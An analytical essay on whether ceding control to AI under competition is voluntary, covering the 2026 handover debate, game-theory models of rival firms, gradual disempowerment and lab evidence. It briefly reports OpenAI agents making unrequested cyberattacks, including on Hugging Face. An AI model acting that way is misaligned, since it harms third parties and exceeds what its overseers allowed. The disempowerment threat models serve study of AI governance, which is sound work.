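# Whether Handing Control to AI Under Competitive Pressure Is Voluntary

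## The claim that humanity could choose to hand control to AI

In a handover, people give AI systems the power to steer humanity's future, without the AI seizing it by force. The idea has long appeared in science fiction, but it became a public argument inside the AI industry in the autumn of 2026, after breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning convinced many insiders that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, would arrive soon. Some of them consider a handover the best future available, and others consider it a surrender. Both camps discuss what "humanity" should choose, but the decision would be made by firms, laboratories and governments that compete with one another. A transfer made under that pressure may not be a choice in the sense that a peaceful handover requires.

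### Replacement, handover and takeover

People in this debate make three different claims and often shift between them. Successionists hold that AI should replace humans, or that it would be acceptable if it did. Handoverists hold that humans should survive and live comfortably while AI decides the direction of civilisation. Many people who endorse neither view predict that AI will end up in control whatever anyone wants.

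In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and fierce critic of Silicon Valley, quotes a definition of successionism by Vox journalist Sigal Samuel. On her account, successionists think that AI is "our rightful heir", expect it to become morally better than humans, and conclude that people should neither hold it down nor train it to share human values, even if humanity goes extinct as a result. Torres objects that the label obscures a neighbouring group, who also want humanity to give way to posthumans but want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with uploaded minds or bodies merged with machines. The difference matters for consent because someone who uploads her own mind decides primarily about herself, while someone who builds a replacement for the species decides for everybody. Torres doubts that this distinction would last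 long, since powerful posthumans would have little reason to spend resources on the people who had stayed as they were.

Richard Sutton is the most eminent scientist to argue for welcoming succession. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial, error and reward, and he won the 2024 Turing Award. In a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he gave a four-step argument that succession, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Strictly, this argument is a forecast, to which Sutton adds a recommendation about how to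 feel. He thinks people can see AIs either as strangers and feel horror, or as their offspring and feel pride, and he recommends the latter.

Near the end of the conversation, after Patel suggested giving AI good values much as parents give them to children, Sutton said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He called this "a very important point", but the interview closed about a minute later and he did not develop it. His earlier argument leaves it unclear whose choice would make the change voluntary, because its first premise is that nobody can decide on humanity's behalf and its last is that the outcome does not depend on what anyone decides.

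Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm and hosts a podcast on posthuman futures, sets a stricter standard. He reserves the phrase "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. An AI would not qualify merely by winning control. The definition therefore requires willingness, but only from the individual reader addressed as "you", even though the successor would determine the future for everyone.

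Outright successionism seems to be rare. The writer Ruxandra Teslo published *Handing over humanity* (2026), her impressions of San Francisco's AI circles, after living in the city for three weeks. She recalls overhearing people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she encountered a milder view, handoverism, much more often. As she describes it, humanity survives "but entrusts the direction of its future to AI".

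Scott Alexander, whose blog *Astral Codex Ten* is widely read in the industry, defended a form of this claim in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". He describes several versions, and Teslo reads him as favouring the fifth, called "God". In this version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning that it wants what is good for them, and then stop giving it directions. "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity," Alexander writes, and he asks why one should not just prompt it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo wonders how anyone could ever establish that the AI was benevolent. If people could, this would be the clearest case of the peaceful version, because they would inspect the AI before deciding and nothing would hurry them.

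An article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing control to AIs that reflect philosophically, on the grounds that they are more likely than humans to answer the important moral questions correctly and less likely to make an enormous moral error. The article also responds to the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise people. It argues that a future without a handoff would probably disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously, because it may well contain digital minds that have no rights. This reply compares how many beings would have a say under each arrangement. It does not address the separate objection that the people now alive might not have agreed to the change.

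Someone can predict that AI will end up in control without approving of it. Elon Musk has said for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave the human race "like pet Labradors", a remark that Mills (2026) quotes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Teslo's essay opens with an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome". He thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he saw no alternative for humanity once it existed. His real fear was that everyone might die. He helps to build the technology although he does not want the result he expects, and he accepts that result because he can imagine a worse one. His attitude is far from Alexander's calm inspection, yet both men could say that they favour a peaceful handover.

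### The quarrel of November 2026

Teslo's main objection is political. She finds it difficult to see what democracy would mean under such an AI, or where "the consent of most of humanity" would come in. The objection holds even if the AI is as kind as Alexander supposes, because nobody would have appointed it to rule. There is also some reason to think that most people would refuse if asked. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls handover "extremely unpopular" with the general public, and cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it, with a higher share inside the companies. The percentages are one observer's guess. If they are roughly right, support for a handover is much higher among the people best placed to carry it out than among the general public.

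Two weeks after Teslo's essay, leaders at AI companies joined the argument. Mills, reporting for Axios, wrote that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, once it can do so safely. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people ought to drive less or stop, and that by extension it becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical, to keep control of anything that AI demonstrably does better. Rivals publicly disagreed. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball had already called the pro-handover view the "silent consensus".

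Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on the day the report appeared. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and said that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the issue to autocracy, saying that a strongman might decide faster but that this was no reason for people to give up governing themselves. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* quotes him calling AI-led government a "terrible idea", the same words Altman had used about a gradual handover earlier that month.

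Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his own earlier remarks, Axios stood by its reporting, and Williams argued that support for handover was a fair inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely and opposes handover, judges the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, but he criticizes what the denials leave out. Most leaders of AI companies know that people do not want a handover, he thinks, but none of them has a workable plan for building superintelligence without one. The only less bad alternative he sees is not to build it.

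### Delegating a task and giving up control

Much of the dispute over Amodei is about which of his remarks concern control at all. Mills lists several. In February 2026 Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems running research groups and giving orders to the humans in them, and described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He has also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even though they will make worse decisions. Castro reports that Amodei defended himself by saying the Axios article confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a particular job from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mowshowitz agrees that some decisions will obviously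 pass to AI, and gives his own coding assistant as an example.

Control is the power to set aims, make the decisions that matter, and revise both later. Handover is the transfer of all of that power, including the power to revise. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They write that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, which can happen while they are alive, well and prosperous. For example, a hospital delegates when it lets a machine perform surgery. A parliament has handed over control if it can no longer overrule or replace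 the system that writes its budgets, even if it still votes on each one.

The parliament can lose control without any formal act. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science because the systems that run these fields have become too complicated. A right to overrule those systems would then be worth little, because people could not tell when to use it.

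By this measure Amodei's self-driving cars are delegation, so his denial holds for them. The economy in which AI decides what to reward is harder to classify. Voters who set the principles of distribution and can rewrite them next year have delegated an enormous administrative job. But if the AI's own judgement of what deserves reward is final, they have handed over a power close to the centre of political life. Amodei noted that the distribution could be "derived from human values", but that does not settle whether people keep control, because an AI could take its values from humans and still leave them no way to change its decisions if they changed their minds.

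### Why the peaceful version needs a voluntary choice

An AI could come to rule in two ways. It could take power without violence by making it plain that resistance was hopeless, or people could give it power. Even if the AI were equally kind and people lived equally comfortably in both cases, the first would be a conquest, just as an army conquers a town that surrenders because it cannot win. The cases differ only in how the AI came to rule, so the distinction between them depends on whether people chose freely. A free choice would make the transfer a gift, perhaps comparable to an aristocracy giving up its privileges without a revolution, and would provide an answer to anyone who later asked by what right the AI governs.

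The claim that humanity could *choose* to hand control to AI depends on the handover being voluntary, a condition that doesn't matter to someone who cares only about results. That person can defend even a bloodless conquest if the AI is good enough.

An act is nonviolent if nobody uses physical force. It is voluntary, in the ordinary sense, if a person does it of her own will and not because someone or something has left her no real choice. The clearest way to make an act involuntary is coercion, in which one agent gets another to act by threatening to make her worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether circumstances that no one is behind can make an act involuntary, and about whether they can count as coercion. Valid consent changes who may do what, as when a homeowner's permission makes someone a guest rather than a trespasser. Normally, the person giving consent must understand what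 she is agreeing to, be fit to decide, and have the right to give what she is giving.

A transfer of control can be nonviolent without being voluntary, and voluntary without being validly consented to. Consent may also be valid even where it is doubtful whether the person acted voluntarily. Suppose that Ines signs a paper that puts her nephew in charge of her money and her house. If he got the signature by threatening to tell the family about an old affair, the transfer was nonviolent but not voluntary. If there was no threat and she signed gladly after reading every line, she acted voluntarily. But if her brother owns half of the house and nobody asked him, her signature gives the nephew no right to that half. Now suppose that the house is hers alone and the nephew is honest, but she signs because she can no longer see well enough to read a bill and no one else has offered to help. She would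 much rather have kept her accounts herself. Some people would call her signature involuntary and others would not, but hardly anyone would accuse the nephew of theft when he pays her electricity bill from her account.

A handover to AI could go right or wrong in any of these ways, and we could not tell which from the absence of violence. Alexander avoids this problem by assuming that people take their time and are satisfied before they act. The people who would really face the decision have less freedom to do that. Mills reports that Amodei told CBS in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Teslo described AI developers who would like some external force to stop them because they feel that they cannot stop on their own. No AI is threatening any of these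 people, and quite possibly no human is either. Each could truthfully say that the decision was their own and that they would have decided otherwise without competitors.

Unlike Ines, firms, laboratories and governments have competitors, and each can see what the others are giving up for speed. Each might hand over control only because the others do.

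## How competition leads each actor to hand over control

Two shipping companies, Alder and Birch, carry the same goods between the same ports. Each can keep people in charge and use AI as a tool (K), or it can hand AI its decisions about prices, routes, buying new ships, and eventually what the company is for (H). Neither company threatens the other, and each must choose without knowing what the other will do.

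Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. It assigns each company a number, called a payoff, for every combination of decisions, and a company prefers outcomes with higher payoffs. Alder and Birch are alike, so the tables below list only Alder's payoffs. Swapping the names gives Birch's.

### Three motives for the same decision

Suppose an AI-run company can undercut a human-run one and take its customers. The directors of one human-run company, Alder, would like to do this to their competitor, Birch, and fear that Birch will do it to them. If both companies hand control to AI, each gives up control without gaining an advantage over the other.

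| Temptation: Alder's payoff | Birch keeps control | Birch hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps control | 2 (both K) | 0 (K against H) |
| Alder hands over | 4 (H against K) | 1 (both H) |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If Birch keeps people in charge, Alder gets 4 by handing over control and 2 by keeping it. If Birch hands over control, Alder gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding out. Alder does better by handing over in both cases, so its directors do not need to guess what Birch will do. Birch's directors reason the same way, so both companies hand over control and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had kept it.

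The directors might care less about the prize and prefer running their own company beside a human-run rival to owning a bigger one they no longer direct. But they still could not compete with Birch if an AI ran it.

| Fear: Alder's payoff | Birch keeps control | Birch hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps control | 4 (both K) | 0 (K against H) |
| Alder hands over | 3 (H against K) | 1 (both H) |

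Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Alder now does best when both companies keep control, because handing over alone would give it 3 instead of 4. If the other company hands over, though, Alder still prefers to hand over too. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both companies keep control and one in which both hand over. In a Nash equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing only its own decision.

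Which outcome occurs depends on what each board expects the other to do. Let p be the probability Alder's board gives to Birch keeping control. Keeping control is then worth 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p to Alder on average, and handing over is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Alder does at least as well by keeping control if 4p ≥ 2p + 1, or p ≥ 1/2. If each board instead gives the other a 40 per cent chance of keeping control, keeping control is worth 1.6 and handing over is worth 1.8, so both boards hand over control even though both dislike the idea of an AI-run company.

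Another possibility is that the directors simply want the change. In that case, they think AI runs shipping companies better than people do, and they would be glad to see the whole industry adopt it, though they would prefer to be the only ones using it.

| Real preference: Alder's payoff | Birch keeps control | Birch hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps control | 2 (both K) | 0 (K against H) |
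| Alder hands over | 4 (H against K) | 3 (both H) |

This ordering is usually called deadlock. As with temptation, handing over scores higher whatever Birch does (4 against 2 if Birch keeps control, and 3 against 0 if it hands over). But here neither company has reason to regret the result, because both prefer an industry run by AI to one run by people.

An outsider who sees two AI-run companies cannot tell which of the three payoff tables they faced, and interviews may not help much. In all three tables, Alder gets 0 if it keeps control and Birch does not, so Alder's chairwoman can truthfully say that the company would have done badly by holding out alone. In the fear game, she can also truthfully say that Alder handed over control only because it expected Birch to. With the payoffs of temptation or real preference, that claim would be false, because Alder would have handed over control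 even if it had been certain that Birch never would.

Offering the two boards a joint refusal, in which both keep humans in control, would be more revealing. Boards in the temptation game would sign, since each prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1, but each would cheat unless someone could punish it. Boards in the fear game would also sign, and they would keep their word as long as they trusted each other. Boards that really prefer AI would decline the offer, because their payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

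The 0 in each table could mean bankruptcy or just a smaller profit. The ranking of the four outcomes is the same either way, but the size of the loss still matters. If the 0 in the fear game becomes −9, Alder's ranking doesn't change, but keeping control is now worthwhile only if 4p − 9(1 − p) ≥ 2p + 1, which requires p to be at least 10/11. A board that was 90 per cent sure that Birch would keep control would still hand over its own. Whether Alder had an acceptable alternative also depends on how bad the 0 is, which the ranking doesn't show.

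### Which game the rivals are playing

Researchers who apply these games to AI disagree about which one fits. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built on game theory, includes a dilemma much like Alder's. The chief strategy officer of one of two dominant AI platforms must choose between phasing in automation, with guarantees for human workers, and automating clients' businesses as fast as possible. If both platforms go slowly, each gives up some profit, but society stays stable and both keep the goodwill of politicians. The officer would do best by automating fast while the rival goes slowly, and worst by going slowly while the rival automates fast. These incentives match the temptation game, although the officer is deciding about other people's jobs and not yet about who runs the platform.

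*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues more generally that a firm does better to race ahead whatever its competitors do. If they hold back, the firm may capture the entire market by accelerating, and if they accelerate, it risks losing its place in the market by holding back. The risk of holding back while others accelerate exists in all three games, so it doesn't help identify which one the firms are playing. An advantage to accelerating even when competitors hold back would rule out a fear game, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects that claim for states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that the technology is so dangerous that each state does better to hold back as long as the other does, though it should race if the other races. That makes the contest a fear game, which the paper calls a "trust dilemma".

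The disagreement is about what an actor gains by going first. If Alder went first, it would win Birch's customers, but its directors would lose the power to change their minds later. An investor who plans to sell next year may consider only the customers. A founder who expects to answer for the company's conduct in twenty years may think the customers aren't worth the loss of control. Both could sit on the same board and still vote the same way, the investor out of temptation and the founder out of fear.

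There is more hope of solving the problem if companies hand over control out of fear rather than temptation. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, and trust between AI companies makes the problem less severe. Temptation can also resemble fear when the same rivals meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other later for handing over. Suppose that Alder and Birch play the temptation game every year, with a constant probability d of another year, and that each keeps control until the other hands over, after which it hands over for good. Keeping control is worth 2 a year, for an expected total of 2/(1 − d). Handing over brings 4 once and then 1 a year, for an expected total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping control is at least as good if d is 2/3 or more. The threat of retaliation fails,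 however, if the first company to hand over can ruin the other before it has time to respond.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a repeated race of this kind. They chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. An unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved the player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. It also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, or that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices.

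The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. This looks like fear, but it could also be temptation, since someone who wants the prize may copy a rival to punish him. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and giving up safety in a game is much less serious than giving up control of a company. Still, the results weaken the explanation that races are reckless because reckless people enter them.

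### How delegation hardens into a loss of control

Alder will probably hand over control one task at a time, without ever voting on whether to do so, and its directors may find out only afterwards that they cannot take the tasks back. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes the early stage of this process in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* Students use AI for their assignments because their classmates do, and artists and programmers use it because competitors would undercut them if they didn't. He calls this "pressured delegation, but not control loss". He then imagines a chief executive whose competitors have AI aides that make faster and better decisions. She gets an aide too, it keeps giving her good advice, and he asks when her job will have shrunk to clicking "yes, go ahead".

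Speed often starts the process. A clerk at Alder takes ten minutes to approve a quotation, while Birch's system answers customers within a second. Alder drops the approval for small cargoes, then for large ones, and eventually for contracts that bind the company for years. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) explains such a sequence by dividing an organisation's costs into human review, AI work and delay. Competition pushes the organisation to reduce the total. If AI is cheap and quick, the easiest saving is to cut human review, first on routine tasks and then on less routine ones, and each cut is reasonable when the managers make it.

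In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "erosion of control". (The third author is Alexandr Wang, who spoke out against a handover in November 2026.) They expect that replacing human managers with AI will come to seem inevitable, even though nobody means to surrender authority, because a company that declines will lose money at once. They also expect that people who try to keep oversight will mostly find that business now moves faster than they can follow.

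People may lose influence well before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on efficiency, but their work reflects values that their human members would not have expressed unaided, important work will drift away from human values while people still do part of it. Alder could therefore be partway to H while it still has a human manager in every office.

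Meanwhile, the company's employees lose the skills they would need to work without the system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can begin before the AI works well. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years on training for it. Alder stops training route planners because it expects to need none in five years. Five years later it has no planners, so it needs the system even if the system works less well than hoped.

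The rest of the business also adapts to the AI. Managers redesign their screens around its output, and the procedures for handling exceptions fall out of use. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* models this as m(t + 1) = m(t) + δs(t), where m measures how far the surrounding work has adapted to a system, s is the system's share of the task, and δ sets the pace. Since s is never negative, m never falls. Even if Alder gives half of the task back to people next year, the adaptation will keep growing, but more slowly.

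Alder's customers and suppliers will also be adapting. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) draws on the economist Brian Arthur, who showed that an inferior product can become the better choice once most people use it, because everyone has learned it and everything else works with it. Hila writes about individual users, for whom trusting AI can be sensible even though everyone's trust together lowers their shared standards of knowledge. A shipping company would be in a similar position if ports accepted bookings only from other machines, because it would need AI just to be their customer.

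Handing over control can eventually become impossible to reverse, or too expensive for anyone to want to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI in this condition to the power grid, which people could in principle switch off. In the fear game, suppose that both companies have handed over control, that each now gets 1, and that both boards still wish they had not. Returning to human control together would give each company 4, minus the cost r of rehiring, retraining and rebuilding, so they gain by returning only if r is less than 3. If r is greater than 3, both boards will refuse an offer of joint human control and will sound just like boards that wanted AI all along, although they acquired that preference by handing over control. Someone who asks them only at this stage whether they are content will therefore learn little about why they did it.

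The process extends beyond companies. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements rather than a sudden takeover. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to pay for labour. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need people to staff the police. If AI does the work, that dependence disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments funded by oil revenue.

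In the milder version of the scenario, people live on shares or public payments while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. No AI needs to seek power for this to happen, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human control could become effectively irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

Their argument also makes joint refusal look harder to achieve. Companies in the temptation game need someone, normally the government, to enforce an agreement. But companies that profit from automation will use part of their growing wealth to influence the government, making it a weaker enforcer as the need for enforcement grows. Governments are under similar pressure from one another, since a state that kept its army free of AI would expect to lose to one that did not. They would also find it hard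 to check on each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that inspectors could once tell a banned Russian missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, and that nothing comparable exists for AI.

These arguments about incentives depend on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a long chip shortage might interrupt it and give Alder time to train route planners again. This possibility is a good reason to doubt that the process must run to its end, but a weaker reason to doubt the competitive pressure, because Alder loses customers to the AI Birch already has.

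### Selection against those who refuse

So far Alder's directors have always given in. Suppose instead that they never do. They keep people in charge, lose customers every year and eventually go bankrupt, and Birch buys their ships. AI then runs those ships too, although nobody at Alder agreed to it. AI can come to control an industry this way without anyone changing their mind, as long as the companies that hand over control grow while those that refuse shrink.

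AI-run companies need not grow much faster to take most of the market. If human-run companies begin with half of the world's cargo and AI-run companies grow 10 per cent a year faster, the human share falls to about 13 per cent after twenty years and to less than 1 per cent after fifty. The result is the same whether companies handed over control from temptation, fear or real preference. How much a company loses by holding out does matter. If holding out only lowers its profit, Alder may survive indefinitely as a small firm for customers who like to deal with people, but if it means bankruptcy, Alder disappears. Kulveit and colleagues assume a severe penalty when they write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

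In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that military and economic competition can shape society in ways that technology alone cannot. He was trying to rescue technological determinism, roughly the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society more than people shape it. Most scholars used the phrase only to dismiss one another's work, and historians who looked closely at how an invention came about always found people arguing and making choices, never technology dictating the result. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Dafoe said that technology may only open a door, but competition "forces us through". Once one group uses a new technology to gain an advantage, the others must either adopt it or lose their resources to groups that have.

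His best example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two hundred years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. In 1853 an American commodore, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return the next year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could from the West. Japan's rulers gave in and kept their country. If they had gone on refusing, a foreign power might well have brought modern weapons to Japan without them.

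The pressure on Japan was unusually visible. Dafoe says groups generally respond to competition before it can destroy them, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than wait for an aeroplane to crash. If a board hands control to AI this year because it foresees bankruptcy in ten years, the records will show only that the board made a decision. Counting bankruptcies would therefore understate how much the threat of bankruptcy influenced the result.

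The most important limit Dafoe puts on his claim is scale. Over a few years, within one company or country, people's ideas and decisions may determine what happens, while competition has its effect over long periods and across many rivals. Competition must also be strong enough to take resources away from those who refuse. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could refuse for so long partly because it was an island.

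Selection might also act on the people who try to keep AI in check. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems sometimes fail and people choose which ones to restore. As long as the systems depend on people to restore them, and people take care to restore the ones that have helped them, selection can favour helpful AI. But finding out which systems deserve help takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, including those who made no effort. In the model, people who avoid this effort come to outnumber those who make it. If the careful people also get some private reward, they can survive, but only when enough others are already being careful, a situation close to that of the two boards in the fear game.

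The model tracks the growth of whole populations and is not a forecast for the shipping trade. Its results also depend on its assumptions about how people and AI systems affect each other. But Lo and Zhao find that the good behaviour people get by restricting AI tends to fade once the restrictions end, and the benefits of restricting competition could fade in the same way. A law that reserved coastal routes for ships under human command would protect Alder as the sea once protected Japan, and the directors could refuse to hand over control for as long as the law lasted.

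## Evidence that control is being ceded because rivals cede it

Alder and Birch are invented, so we can stipulate what their directors want, but nobody has a payoff table for a real company. A company is under competitive compulsion if it hands over control because keeping it would mean losing badly to rivals that have handed over theirs. Showing that this has happened takes evidence that the company has passed decisions to AI, that it did so because of what its rivals were doing, and that it would rather it and its rivals had all left those decisions with people.

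Each of these can occur without the others. A hospital that lets AI read X-rays because the AI reads them better has delegated control, but it might have done so even if it were the only hospital in the country. A newspaper that buys an AI editor because other newspapers have one, and is then happy with it, acted under pressure but would not join a collective refusal to use AI editors. A film studio may want an industry-wide ban, but it has not yet ceded any control if its staff still make every decision.

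Most of the public evidence concerns racing to build AI, which is different from ceding control to it. A laboratory could race for ten years with people choosing every experiment, and an insurer could let an old model settle all its claims without racing anybody. In AI research, though, racing can lead to ceding control. If AI does research faster than people, a laboratory that wants to stay ahead has a reason to let AI choose the experiments, and that AI then influences what the next one is like. The industry calls the full version, in which each AI builds its successor, recursive self-improvement. Because racing leads to ceding control most directly in AI research, the laboratories are the best place to look for compulsion.

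### How much research the laboratories have delegated

Anthropic has published the most direct figure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (September 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The share was below 1 per cent in February.

Leading research is a bigger thing to delegate than writing code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that Claude had already reached that share by the middle of the year. But a programmer who asks for code and checks it still decides what the code is for, whereas whoever leads a project decides what to try next and when to give up. Even so, 26 per cent is not yet a handover if people choose the company's aims and can take the projects back. Whether they can depends on how closely they follow the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding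 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how well its staff can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do, a measure that matters more to the question of control than the 26 per cent.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, spent about eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Delegating work to AI therefore seems to be speeding up Anthropic's development.

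It is harder to tell whether Anthropic delegates because of its rivals, because a monopolist would also want its research done sooner and more cheaply. But the company writes that it would expect its measurements to shift if laboratories coordinated on the pace of development, which suggests that the current measurements depend partly on the lack of an agreement. It does not specify there which measurements would change or by how much.

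Competition also limits what outsiders can find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether rivals are pushing Anthropic to delegate without seeing this evidence.

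An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gives a more general account in a post reproduced by Mowshowitz. He grants that it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but he thinks that betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of any organisation's success in recent decades. Whatever goal organisations begin with, he writes, they converge on bringing that future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it". He describes both delegation and pressure, and the process resembles the selection that would ruin Alder if it refused. But this is one insider's impression, and he gives no data. Organisations that prospered for other reasons may also have had more money to spend on computers. He also does not say whether those organisations would have preferred that none of them had to give so much.

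### Builders who ask for a brake

Many of the people building AI have said publicly that they would like a way to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement later had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division; and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.

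The signatories warn that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They write that society may need the option to buy time, but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down on their own. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

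Leo Gao of OpenAI and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented in a personal capacity. Gao called the situation a deadly race and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Their remarks fit Teslo's report that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them.

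The statement is about as strong as testimony of pressure can be, because it comes from over a thousand people who work under that pressure and from the executives who decide how to respond to it. It is weaker evidence that they would prefer to refuse jointly. The signatories request an option to slow down and do not ask anybody to slow down now. A company that never meant to use that option could endorse the request as easily as one that was desperate for it. The request also concerns how fast AI takes over AI research, and a world that paced that process perfectly could still hand control to AI several years later.

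Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development during the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that each laboratory give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Limiting the rate of progress would require other companies to take part, and some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult.

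Altman and Musk also said that development needed to slow down. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and said it did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. The report lists domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated effort.

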